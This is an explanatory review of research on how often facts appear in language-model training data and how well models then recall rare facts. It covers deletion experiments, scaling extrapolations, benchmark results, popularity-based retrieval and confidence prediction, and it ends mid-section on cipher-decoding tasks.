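
One weakness of this control is that accuracy is low when the two entities share so few documents, which leaves little room for a correlation with anything. Also, if two famous names share fewer than five documents in a corpus of hundreds of gigabytes, the linker may well have identified one of them wrongly. A more convincing control would be to check whether accuracy still rises with the fame of the person in the question among questions that all have about 1,000 relevant documents.

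### Are questions about rare facts just harder?

Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by measuring human accuracy. They took items from Natural Questions that five people had answered and marked one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate.

However, these people could see the relevant text from Wikipedia, so their accuracy measures how hard it is to find the answer on a page and how well readers agree about it. The researchers suggest that people did well on rare questions because these more often ask for simple facts and because the Wikipedia pages on rare entities are shorter. The result makes it unlikely that the rare questions are badly worded or have unreliable answer keys, but it doesn't show that their answers are as easy to recall as those to common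 questions. The name of an obscure village might be harder to produce than "London" after the same number of exposures, for example because the tokeniser splits it into more pieces.

Testing people without the text wouldn't solve the problem, because people also encounter rare facts less often. They would probably do worse on them even if the questions were no harder in other ways.

In a more useful test, the researchers gave GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, along with two solved examples. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare questions, and it now fell as the number of relevant documents increased, as it had for people. The models could therefore interpret the rare questions and pick out the answers, and had trouble only when they had to produce those answers from their parameters.

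### Training without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the relevant documents cause the higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, which contains 305 gigabytes of text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency bin and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two on the sampled questions. Nearly all of the deleted text must have been relevant to the common questions, because 100 questions with at most 10 documents each account for at most 1,000 documents.

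The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, and the difference between them was small.

This experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares the two models on the same questions. Each question's wording, answer and length of names are the same for both models, so these can't explain the drop in accuracy, which comes from removing the documents.

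The experiment doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents, because it always reduces that number to zero. Suppose a model correctly answers a question with 10,000 relevant documents and fails after all of them are removed. The model might have needed thousands of them, or 50 might have been enough. To measure how accuracy changes with the number of documents, researchers have to insert a fact into the training data a chosen number of times.

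The experiment is least informative about the rare facts that the paper's title refers to. If the first model answers only 10% of the questions in a bin correctly, deleting documents can't lower its accuracy by more than 10 points. With 100 questions in the bin, the standard error on an accuracy of 10% is 3 points, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect. The small difference in these bins could mean that rare documents have no effect, or that they do affect the few questions the model could answer.

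The results also don't show how much of the original correlation is causal. Suppose the first model's accuracy in three bins, ordered from the rarest facts to the most common, is 10%, 30% and 50%. If the second model gets 8% in every bin, the relevant documents explain the whole rise. If it gets 8%, 20% and 32%, more than half of the rise remains without those documents and must have another cause. Kandpal and colleagues report that accuracy drops most from the first model to the second on the most common facts, which is true in both cases.

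Because the deletion left less text, the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, which could have made the drop larger. The researchers tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had removed, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A model trained on C4 with a random 30% removed would have been a better comparison. Still, a slight general decline can't easily explain the large drop on common questions.

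Deleting whole documents also removes more than the fact in question. For example, deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence removes much of the material on Dante's life, including his exile. The model may then fail to recall his birthplace partly because it has learned less about him.

### The extrapolation to a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more data would greatly improve accuracy on rare facts. At a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold rise in relevant documents, a corpus with five times as much similar text would add only about 7 points. They also expected little gain from adding new sources, because questions ranked very similarly by number of relevant documents across the corpora they examined.

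They then plotted BLOOM's accuracy on the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the number of parameters. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than one quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match the accuracy of the human raters or of a strong trained question-answering system on these items. The paper's introduction instead gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example of the size needed.

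The larger number is about 5.7 million times the size of the largest BLOOM model and the smaller is about 5,700 times its size, a thousandfold difference. Small changes in an extrapolation like this can greatly change the result. For example, if each tenfold increase in parameters added 5 points, raising the target accuracy by 15 points would make the required model a thousand times larger. The researchers found similar trends with other models and with TriviaQA, but the required size varied.

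The close fit doesn't make the extrapolation reliable. The BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of about 300, or 2.5 powers of ten, and the line has to continue for almost another seven to reach 10¹⁸ parameters. The comparison is also demanding, since the extrapolation estimates how large a model must be to answer from memory as well as the human raters, who had the text in front of them, or the trained system, which retrieves passages before it answers.

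Most importantly, only model size changes along the line. The calculation assumes that future models would learn from similar data in a similar way and answer immediately after seeing four examples. Besides increasing model size, Kandpal and colleagues suggested making several passes over a smaller corpus, using a training objective that gives more weight to important facts, and ordering the training data to reduce forgetting. So the number is better read as an argument against relying on size alone than as a forecast of how large a model with good knowledge of rare facts would be.

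### Retrieving the text instead

The models' success with a supplied passage suggests a remedy called retrieval, in which the system searches for the relevant text when someone asks the question. The model can then answer correctly even if the fact appears only once in the searchable collection, as long as the search finds it.

Kandpal and colleagues retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rarer words more weight. They put the three highest-ranked paragraphs for each question into the prompt. They did the same for the solved examples, and made sure that at least one paragraph for each example contained its answer, so that the examples showed that the paragraphs were useful.

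With these paragraphs, the GPT-Neo models were more accurate at every frequency. The gain was largest on questions about rare facts, where the low accuracy largely disappeared. Frequency still had some influence because BM25 was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for questions with few relevant documents.

This test favours retrieval because Natural Questions takes its answers from Wikipedia, so the collection that BM25 searched very likely contained them. Finding a fact recorded only in a local newspaper would require a wider search, which would return more irrelevant results. Retrieval also takes time and can return misleading text, so later researchers have studied when a model should use it, often using an entity's popularity as a guide.

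### Rare facts in the models of 2025 and 2026

*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same pattern in large commercial models. It divided entities into a popular "head", a middle "torso" and an obscure "tail", and the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B fell from each group to the next. Even on popular entities, GPT-4 got only 48% of the general-knowledge questions right.

Models have since become so good at trivia that TriviaQA and Natural Questions no longer separate the best ones, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a harder set made up mostly of questions about obscure facts. Haas and colleagues removed duplicates and corrected errors to produce a version with 1,000 questions. One question is how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season.

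The models took the test closed-book, without search or other tools. Google DeepMind (2025) later published a result for Gemini 3 Pro, and the research organisation Epoch AI has run the test on newer models. Its page on one of them, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, also lists the highest score of any model Epoch AI had tested as of November 2026.

| Model | Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified | Source |
|---|---|---|
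| GPT-4o | 34.4% | Haas and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | Haas and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | Epoch AI |
| Best model by November 2026 | 94% | Epoch AI |

Some of the differences between models come from how readily they guess. In the test by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, or 19.2% of all questions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asking for their best guess. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the new instruction reduced refusals from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired its older scores. Guessing can't explain much of the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because both answered at least about 98% of the questions even without that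 instruction.

A more serious concern is that models may have been trained on the test itself. The SimpleQA questions and answers are public, and Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included them. A model trained on them could recall an obscure fact even if it is very rare elsewhere in the training data. Such training could also have raised the 94% score.

Leakage is less likely to be the main explanation for at least one of these gains, because it was measured on a partly private test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions, half of them unpublished. The researchers chose questions that were difficult for several open models and checked that Wikipedia contained the answers. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors on this test than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SimpleQA Verified, the error rate fell by about 39%, from 45.5% to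 27.9%.

Scores on another test, AA-Omniscience, are harder to compare with these accuracies because it also penalizes wrong answers. The best result is 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model can improve its score by knowing more or by making fewer false claims. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 mainly through higher accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor mainly because its hallucination rate was 51% rather than 92%. Accuracy is more relevant than the overall score to the relation between frequency and recall.

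### Did the extrapolation hold?

The extrapolation was almost certainly wrong as a forecast of what it would take to answer obscure questions from memory. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their sizes, but at one byte each, one quintillion parameters would fill the memory of a million servers with a terabyte apiece. No model is remotely that large. If the 94% score is even roughly right, a much smaller model can recall most of the facts in a test its designers intended to be difficult.

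There is no direct test, however. Haas and colleagues didn't count relevant documents, and outsiders can't do so for the commercial models in the table. They note that some SimpleQA answers may appear on only a few websites, but that doesn't show that a typical question has fewer than 100 relevant documents in a modern training corpus. People also chose the questions partly because earlier models got them wrong, which is different from choosing them because the facts are rare. Repeating the original analysis on a recent model with public training data would settle much of this.

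The narrower claim about BLOOM may still be correct, because nobody has tested it by training a quintillion-parameter model on BLOOM's data. But training has changed a great deal since BLOOM. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that the largest models of the time learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Olmo 3 learned from about 6 trillion in its first stage alone. In a corpus ten times larger with a similar mix of text, a fact that had 50 relevant documents would have about 500. At the slope measured for BLOOM, this would add about 10 points, far too little to explain the newer scores. Recent models can also produce intermediate text before they answer, which matters even for simple facts.

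### Facts that models store but don't recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even when its parameters contain the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate missing facts from facts that a model has stored but can't easily recall.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. In one task, the model had to complete the final sentence, and in the other, it had to answer a question that replaced that sentence. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right in at least one task.

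The model then had to answer four questions without the surrounding text. Two kept the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The fact counted as known only if the model passed all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without thinking (producing intermediate text first), and 11–12% when they answered with it.

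Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Least viewed pages | Most viewed pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | about 21 points |
| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

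They conclude that current models have stored most of the rare facts in their test, and that the main difficulty is now recall. This changes the usual interpretation of Kandpal and colleagues' results but doesn't contradict their measurements. In that earlier work, models had to answer questions immediately and without supporting text, so failing to recall a stored fact counted as an error like any other.

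The explanation may also differ between older and newer models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Smaller Gemma models also had a much wider encoding gap between rare and popular facts than Gemini 3 Pro. As model size increased within the family, a growing share of errors involved facts the models had encoded. If this holds more generally, adding parameters alone would eventually bring diminishing returns on rare facts, for a reason left out of the original extrapolation.

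However, the scoring creates part of the difference between encoding and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any one task or question about a rare fact and a 96% chance for a popular one, and its results are independent. It would be scored as encoding 99% of the rare facts and 99.8% of the popular ones, but as knowing only 66% and 85%. These invented chances produce nearly the same recall gap as the one in the table, without any special problem with recall. In reality, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so scoring probably accounts for only part of the gap.

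The Wikipedia text could also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. The effect of thinking is better evidence for their view. Models designed for thinking used it to recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise failed to recall, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each question concerned a single fact, so the models had little need for multi-step reasoning. But encoded facts may be easier overall, which would also make them easier to recover.

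Frequency still seems to matter in these models. Even with thinking, Gemini 3 Pro was 12.5 points better at recalling facts from popular pages than from less popular ones. Page views are a rough proxy for pretraining frequency, and any fact in an English Wikipedia article is fairly prominent compared with most of the long tail.

Tests like these leave out facts that nobody has written a question about. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) instead had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims and contained too little evidence to decide on another 30.5%. Some of these undecided claims may be correct recollections of very rare documents and others plausible inventions, but Saeed and Razniewski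 could not tell which.

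## Obscure entities and prediction of single answers

Counting the documents relevant to a question requires knowing the answer. For example, someone has to know that Dante was born in Florence to count the documents that mention both. The answers are available when analysing test results, but a system that has to decide whether to trust a model on a new question has only the question. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, therefore tried to predict accuracy from the popularity of the entity asked about. Knowing that average accuracy rises with popularity is not enough for such a system, because it has to judge how likely one particular answer is to be right.

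### PopQA and page views

Mallen and colleagues built a dataset called PopQA from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relation. They chose 16 relations, such as occupation, place of birth and director, and wrote one question template for each. This gave them about 14,000 questions.

Most Wikidata entities are obscure, so a random sample would have contained too few popular ones. To include more, the researchers looked up how often each subject's names appeared in an 800-megabyte sample of C4. For each fact, they drew a random number *R* between 0 and 1 and kept the fact only if the subject's frequency was greater than e^(8*R* − 6). A subject with eight or more matches always passed, one with a single match passed three times in four, and one with no matches never passed. PopQA therefore leaves out many of the least mentioned entities, and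 a model's overall accuracy on it depends partly on this sampling rule.

As their measure of popularity, the researchers used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which Wikipedia supplies to anyone.

They tested ten models closed-book: four from the GPT-Neo family, four OPT models from Meta and two versions of GPT-3. A response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere, which is more lenient than the exact match Kandpal and colleagues required. GPT-3 got 35% of the questions right, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model got 25%.

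The researchers then correlated the logarithm of popularity with correctness, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003, the stronger version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Low accuracy limits this correlation, but not enough to explain correlations this low. If log popularity follows a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.78 for a model with 35% accuracy and about 0.58 for one with 10%.

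Larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, accuracy was 15% for GPT-Neo 6B, 16% for GPT-Neo 20B and 19% for davinci-003. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because davinci-003 was trained on different text and had no solved examples in its prompt, while the GPT-Neo models had 15.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by training models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the same text, the English Wikipedia. The larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks (stretches of text that a model processes as one unit), but size made little difference for rarer facts. All three models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

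### Answers that a model can guess

The relation a question asks about also affects how well popularity predicts accuracy. Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy and no trend with popularity for questions about which country something is in. For questions about directors, authors and occupations, accuracy was lower and the larger models did much better on popular subjects.

A likely reason is that models can guess some answers without knowing the fact. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and if a relation has few possible answers, a model can give the most common one, such as red for a question about colour. In EntityQuestions, another dataset in the study, some subjects' names contain the answer. One question asks for the capital of the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", which is Marseille. Many of the obscure subjects in questions about capitals have names like this, so accuracy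 on these questions was high at both ends of the popularity range and lower in the middle. When accuracy follows this U shape, its correlation with popularity can be positive or negative, depending on which half of the range has more questions.

Guessing from a name can also produce a wrong answer. When the researchers asked which country Pierre is in, davinci-003 answered France, but the question referred to the city in South Dakota.

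Successful guesses raise accuracy on obscure entities, which flattens the slope. The flat result for countries therefore doesn't show that the models had learned the locations of obscure and famous places equally well. Comparing films by popular and obscure directors is a better test of recall, because a film's title rarely reveals who directed it.

Popularity is also the same for any two questions about the same subject. Dante has the same number of page views whether the question is about his birthplace or his mother's name, though far more texts mention his birthplace. Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, found that models can retain popular relations of less common entities. They used the frequencies of both the entity and the relation to decide when to look up an answer.

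### Why binned plots look stronger than single predictions

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, with 100 in each of four frequency bins. Someone who knows only a question's bin has to guess whether the model's answer is right. With invented results, the best guesses are:

| Bin | Right answers | Wrong answers | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 30 | 70 | Wrong | 70 |
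| Second | 40 | 60 | Wrong | 60 |
| Third | 50 | 50 | Either | 50 |
| Most frequent | 60 | 40 | Right | 60 |
| All | 180 | 220 | | 240 |

The bin averages of 30, 40, 50 and 60% lie on a straight line, so the correlation between bin number and average accuracy is 1. If each bin covers a tenfold range of frequency, the slope is also close to the one Kandpal and colleagues measured for BLOOM. Yet the best guesses about whether each answer is right are correct for only 240 of the 400 answers, or 60%. Always guessing "wrong" would be correct for 55%.

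Across the 400 individual items, the correlation between frequency and correctness is only about 0.22. The variance of the four bin averages is 0.0125, while the variance of the right-or-wrong scores is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Frequency therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance between items, and the correlation is the square root of this share.

A third measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher frequency than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless predictor has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The example has 180 × 220 = 39,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer is in a higher bin in 20,100 of them and in the same bin in 9,400, so the AUC is (20,100 + 4,700) / 39,600, or about 0.63.

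The plot makes the relationship look much stronger than the correlation across individual items does, because averaging removes the differences within each bin. In the most frequent bin, 40 answers out of 100 are still wrong, and frequency doesn't help identify which ones. With 10,000 questions per bin instead of 100, the plot would be smoother, because the standard error of each average would fall from about 5 points to 0.5. The correlation across items would remain 0.22, so predictions of single answers would not improve.

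GPT-3's correlation of roughly 0.4 on PopQA is much better than this. If log popularity follows normal distributions with equal variance for right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.4 at 35% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74. A randomly chosen right answer would then concern a more popular subject than a randomly chosen wrong one about three times in four.

### Training-data counts and the model's own confidence

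Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested prediction on individual items using counts from the actual training data. They used two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on the 1.3-trillion-token RedPajama corpus. They split each question into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens, counted how often each sequence appeared in the corpus, and averaged the counts. They did the same with shorter sequences from the model's answers.

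On TriviaQA and on an open-ended version of Natural Questions, the counts for the question had an AUC of about 0.6. The average log probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer was a better predictor on all the datasets. On TriviaQA, the three-token scores for questions with right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, but the difference in their means was highly significant (*p* = 0.000027) because the sample was large.

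Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on samples in which half the answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, a small decision tree that used only the answer's log-probability was correct 77.3% of the time. Adding counts and the question's log-probability raised this to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. The gain on Natural Questions was larger, from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a cut-off on the answer's log-probability already gave 64.2%. Part of the gain came from detecting outputs that repeated the "Q:" from the prompt instead of answering.

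An AUC of 0.6 probably understates how well pretraining frequency could predict single answers. The counts behind it measure how common the question's wording is, so a sequence like "on Feb 21" contributes as much as one that identifies the subject. Counting how often the subject appears together with the model's proposed answer would come closer to measuring how often the fact appears in the pretraining data, and it wouldn't require knowing the correct answer.

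But a pair can be frequent even when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that very frequent generated answers were often wrong, which they attributed to memorised or templated text. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) describes overconfident errors in which the wrong answer is popular or often appears with the entity in the question, and uses popularity to correct the model's confidence. For example, a model might name a country's largest city as its capital, and a high co-occurrence count would wrongly suggest that the answer is correct.

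In newer models, stated confidence can predict very well whether an answer is correct. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had two models state their confidence along with their answers to 99 TriviaQA questions. The AUC was 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Anthropic's Sonnet, but the DeepSeek model answered 90.9% of the questions correctly, so its AUC depends on only nine wrong answers. The study didn't compare confidence with frequency, and its models were much stronger than Zhang and colleagues', so the difference between the two sets of AUCs doesn't show how much better confidence predicts accuracy than counts do.

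Unlike confidence, a question's frequency also can't predict which of a model's answers to that question will be right, because it is the same for every attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined whether a model's hidden states, its internal activations, predict a correct answer before the model gives it. For predictions across different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty. But they could distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which a question's difficulty can't do either.

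### Where page views and true counts differ

Readers may become interested in an entity long after a developer has collected a model's training data. An actor in a new hit series can have millions of page views but hardly appear in an older corpus. Conversely, many web pages may mention a small town that few people look up.

Gottesman and colleagues could compare page views with true counts because they had labelled the entities throughout their training corpus. To do this, they combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks with an entity linker and software that resolves expressions such as "the team" or "his hometown". They plotted the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA against five measures: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, and the numbers of chunks that mention the subject, the answer, and both. Accuracy most closely followed the number of chunks that mention both. They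 found the same trend in models trained on more than Wikipedia.

This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that counts of pairs predict accuracy better than counts of single names. Accuracy was also much higher on frequent pairs, with Gottesman and colleagues' best model answering 66% of those questions correctly but only 7.4% of all PopQA questions. Always predicting "wrong" for this model would be correct 92.6% of the time, so AUC is more informative here than the share of correct predictions.

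Even accurate pair counts left much of what the model learned and forgot unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues tested the model every 20,000 training steps and counted how often each pair appeared between tests. The model learned 8% of the facts whose pairs appeared only 1 to 10 times, and forgot 5.2% of those whose pairs appeared more than 1,000 times. Among these frequent pairs, the model tended to answer correctly when more of the text named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. This is another correlation, and the researchers suggest replacing the indirect mentions with names to test whether it is causal.

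Each Wikipedia page describes one entity, so page views are counted separately for entities that share a name. Simple text searches count them together. When Gottesman and colleagues searched for entities by their standard names, precision fell to 84% as they retrieved more text. Adding alternative names and ignoring capital letters reduced it to 27%, while the precision of their labelled index stayed above 97%. An inaccurate count of an entity's mentions in the training data may therefore predict a model's accuracy no better than page views do.

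To improve on page views, *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines them with the length of the Wikipedia page, links from other entities and the number of external databases that list the entity. It also weights each type of entity by models' average scores on questions about that type. The weights may improve its estimates of difficulty, but they make the combined measure unsuitable for testing whether popularity predicts accuracy, because the measure already includes accuracy.

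For models with open weights but unpublished training data, the weights may contain information about frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as a country's capital or a band's lead singer. For each relation, they looked for a linear formula that turns the model's internal vector for a subject into its vector for the answer. They then tested whether editing the subject's vector with this formula made the model give a different, chosen answer. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in training.

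The 0.82 is not comparable with Mallen and colleagues' 0.4, because Merullo and colleagues averaged over all the facts in each relation. Like binning, this removes most of the variation between single facts. The average can also miss large exceptions. Given five solved examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the whole corpus.

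Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from a model's behaviour how often an answer had appeared in its training data. They fitted a statistical model on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J. Using log-probability and accuracy, it estimated the count to within a factor of ten in 42% of cases, compared with 31% for always guessing the average count. With the measures of linear structure, it did so in 65% of cases. The method can still fail badly on single facts. It estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" from the question about Prince William's mother but 131 from the one about Prince Harry's. The true count was 27,094.

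### Retrieving text only for obscure entities

Mallen and colleagues used the popularity of a question's subject to decide when a model should look something up. If the popularity was below a threshold, the system retrieved a Wikipedia paragraph and added it to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answered from its parameters. They chose the most accurate threshold for each relation on 75% of PopQA, tested it on the remaining 25%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

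Such a rule can help even if popularity predicts single answers poorly, because it only has to choose the method with the higher average accuracy at each level of popularity. Suppose retrieval gives 45% accuracy in all four bins of the invented example. Always retrieving and never retrieving would then both give 45% overall. Retrieving only in the two rarest bins would give (45 + 45 + 50 + 60) / 4 = 50%.

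The best version in the study reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated every question the same way. It used davinci-003 with Contriever, a neural search system, for questions about less popular subjects. It used GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage before answering, for questions about popular ones. The gain therefore came from combining two ways of supplying context as well as from skipping unnecessary searches.

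Always retrieving was worse because some paragraphs misled the model. The researchers compared davinci-003's direct answers with its answers after a Contriever search:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and made 10% of them wrong. Always choosing the right answer when either the retrieval or the no-retrieval answer was correct would have given 51% accuracy, compared with 41% for always retrieving. When retrieval made an answer wrong, the retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time. For example, davinci-003 correctly named the director of the film *Black* without retrieval, but answered "Noel Black" after the search returned a biography of that director. A better search system would cause fewer such errors, which would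 also reduce the benefit of skipping the search for popular subjects.

The rule also halved the cost of using GPT-3 on PopQA, and on EntityQuestions it cut the cost by 15% with no loss of accuracy compared with always retrieving. Smaller models gained little because their own answers were rarely better than those based on retrieved text, so the rule made them search almost every time. The rule requires the system to identify both the subject and the relation, which is easy with PopQA's templates but harder with questions that people write.

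Later systems have used both corpus counts and signals from the model. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) retrieves according to how often entities appear, alone and together, in the pretraining corpus. For entities with at most 10 occurrences, it was 10 to 17 points more accurate than the same model without retrieval. DRAGIN and FLARE, which rely on the model's internal signals, gained almost nothing on these entities. The paper suggests that models don't have a strong enough signal of uncertainty about rare entities. But both methods did trigger searches, so poor queries or unhelpful results could also explain the small gains.

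The internal methods became competitive for entities with 11 to 1,000 occurrences. Above 1,000 occurrences, their accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to overconfidence, while *QuCo-RAG*'s continued to rise. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result that log-probability predicts better than counts overall, because counts can still be more useful for very rare or very common entities.

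None of these approaches is consistently best. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 methods on six datasets and found that established measures of a model's uncertainty were often more useful than recent, more complex systems. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) instead used information from outside the model, including each entity's popularity, measured by page views, and the number of facts a database holds about it. These two measures were so highly correlated that one of the paper's combined methods left out popularity.

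### Stored facts and reasoning before answering

A popularity threshold treats every wrong answer as a reason to search, but the model may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that such failures are now common, especially with rare facts. Thinking before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for the least viewed fifth of pages and by 11.3 points for the most viewed fifth.

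Thinking helped more with rare facts in percentage points, but the model also had more failures to correct there. Without thinking, it failed to recall 36.7% of the stored rare facts and 15.4% of the stored popular ones. Thinking removed a larger share of the failures on popular facts, about 73% compared with about 55% on rare facts.

This also makes the result easier to reconcile with findings on GenRead, an early method in which the model writes a passage before answering. Mallen and colleagues found that GenRead improved GPT-3's overall accuracy but still did poorly on less popular subjects. GPT-3 may not have stored many of the facts about those subjects, in which case writing a passage from memory could not supply them.

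Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why thinking helps models answer questions that need no chain of reasoning. One mechanism is that the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. The researchers tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with meaningless filler text. The other mechanism is priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the right answer easier to produce. If priming matters, models could do worse on rare entities because they have fewer related facts to draw on, although neither team tested this directly.

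Calderon and colleagues also checked whether thinking helped only by producing more varied answers, one of which might happen to be right. In the models designed for thinking, thinking made correct answers to the same question more consistent, which is evidence against that explanation.

Their evidence for stored but inaccessible facts also includes their results on reversed questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, however, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. This suggests that the models had stored the connection in both directions, but with only four options, a model can also find the correct answer by eliminating unlikely ones.

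The leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only by thinking, which takes time and computation. Popularity only weakly predicts when thinking is needed. Even without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled most of the stored facts from the least viewed pages, so the best guess for any one of those facts is still that the model will recall it.

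## Ciphers and other rule-based tasks with unlikely answers

Decoding a simple cipher requires knowing only the alphabet and the rule, not obscure people or places. A strange sentence takes no more steps to decode than an ordinary one of the same length. In *Embers of Autoregression*, which also contains the list-counting test described earlier, McCoy, Yao and colleagues used such tasks to find out whether a language model's accuracy depends on probability even when a fixed rule determines the answer.

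The researchers based their predictions on the training objective of the two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that the models would do better on tasks that are common in such text, and on items whose correct answer is probable as a piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach computational-level analysis, which means explaining a system's behaviour by the problem it has to solve.

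### Decoding by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A shift of 13 is usually called rot-13. S is the 19th letter, 19 + 13 = 32, and 32 − 26 = 6, so S becomes F, the 6th letter. The full phrase "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The reader decodes the message by moving each letter back 13 places. Moving forward 13 places gives the same result, because 13 is half of 26, so encoding and decoding are the same operation.

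With a shift of 2, "Stay here!" becomes "Uvca jgtg!". Decoding it is the same procedure with less counting.

Each prompt included the shift and "Stay here!" as a solved example. The models had to decode a new sentence without writing out any steps. Each condition had 100 sentences averaging about 99 characters, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole sentence matched. This scoring magnifies small differences in per-word accuracy. If a sentence has 17 words and errors are independent, a model that decodes 96% of words correctly gets about half the sentences right, while one that decodes 89% gets about 14%.

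### Why the answer's probability should matter

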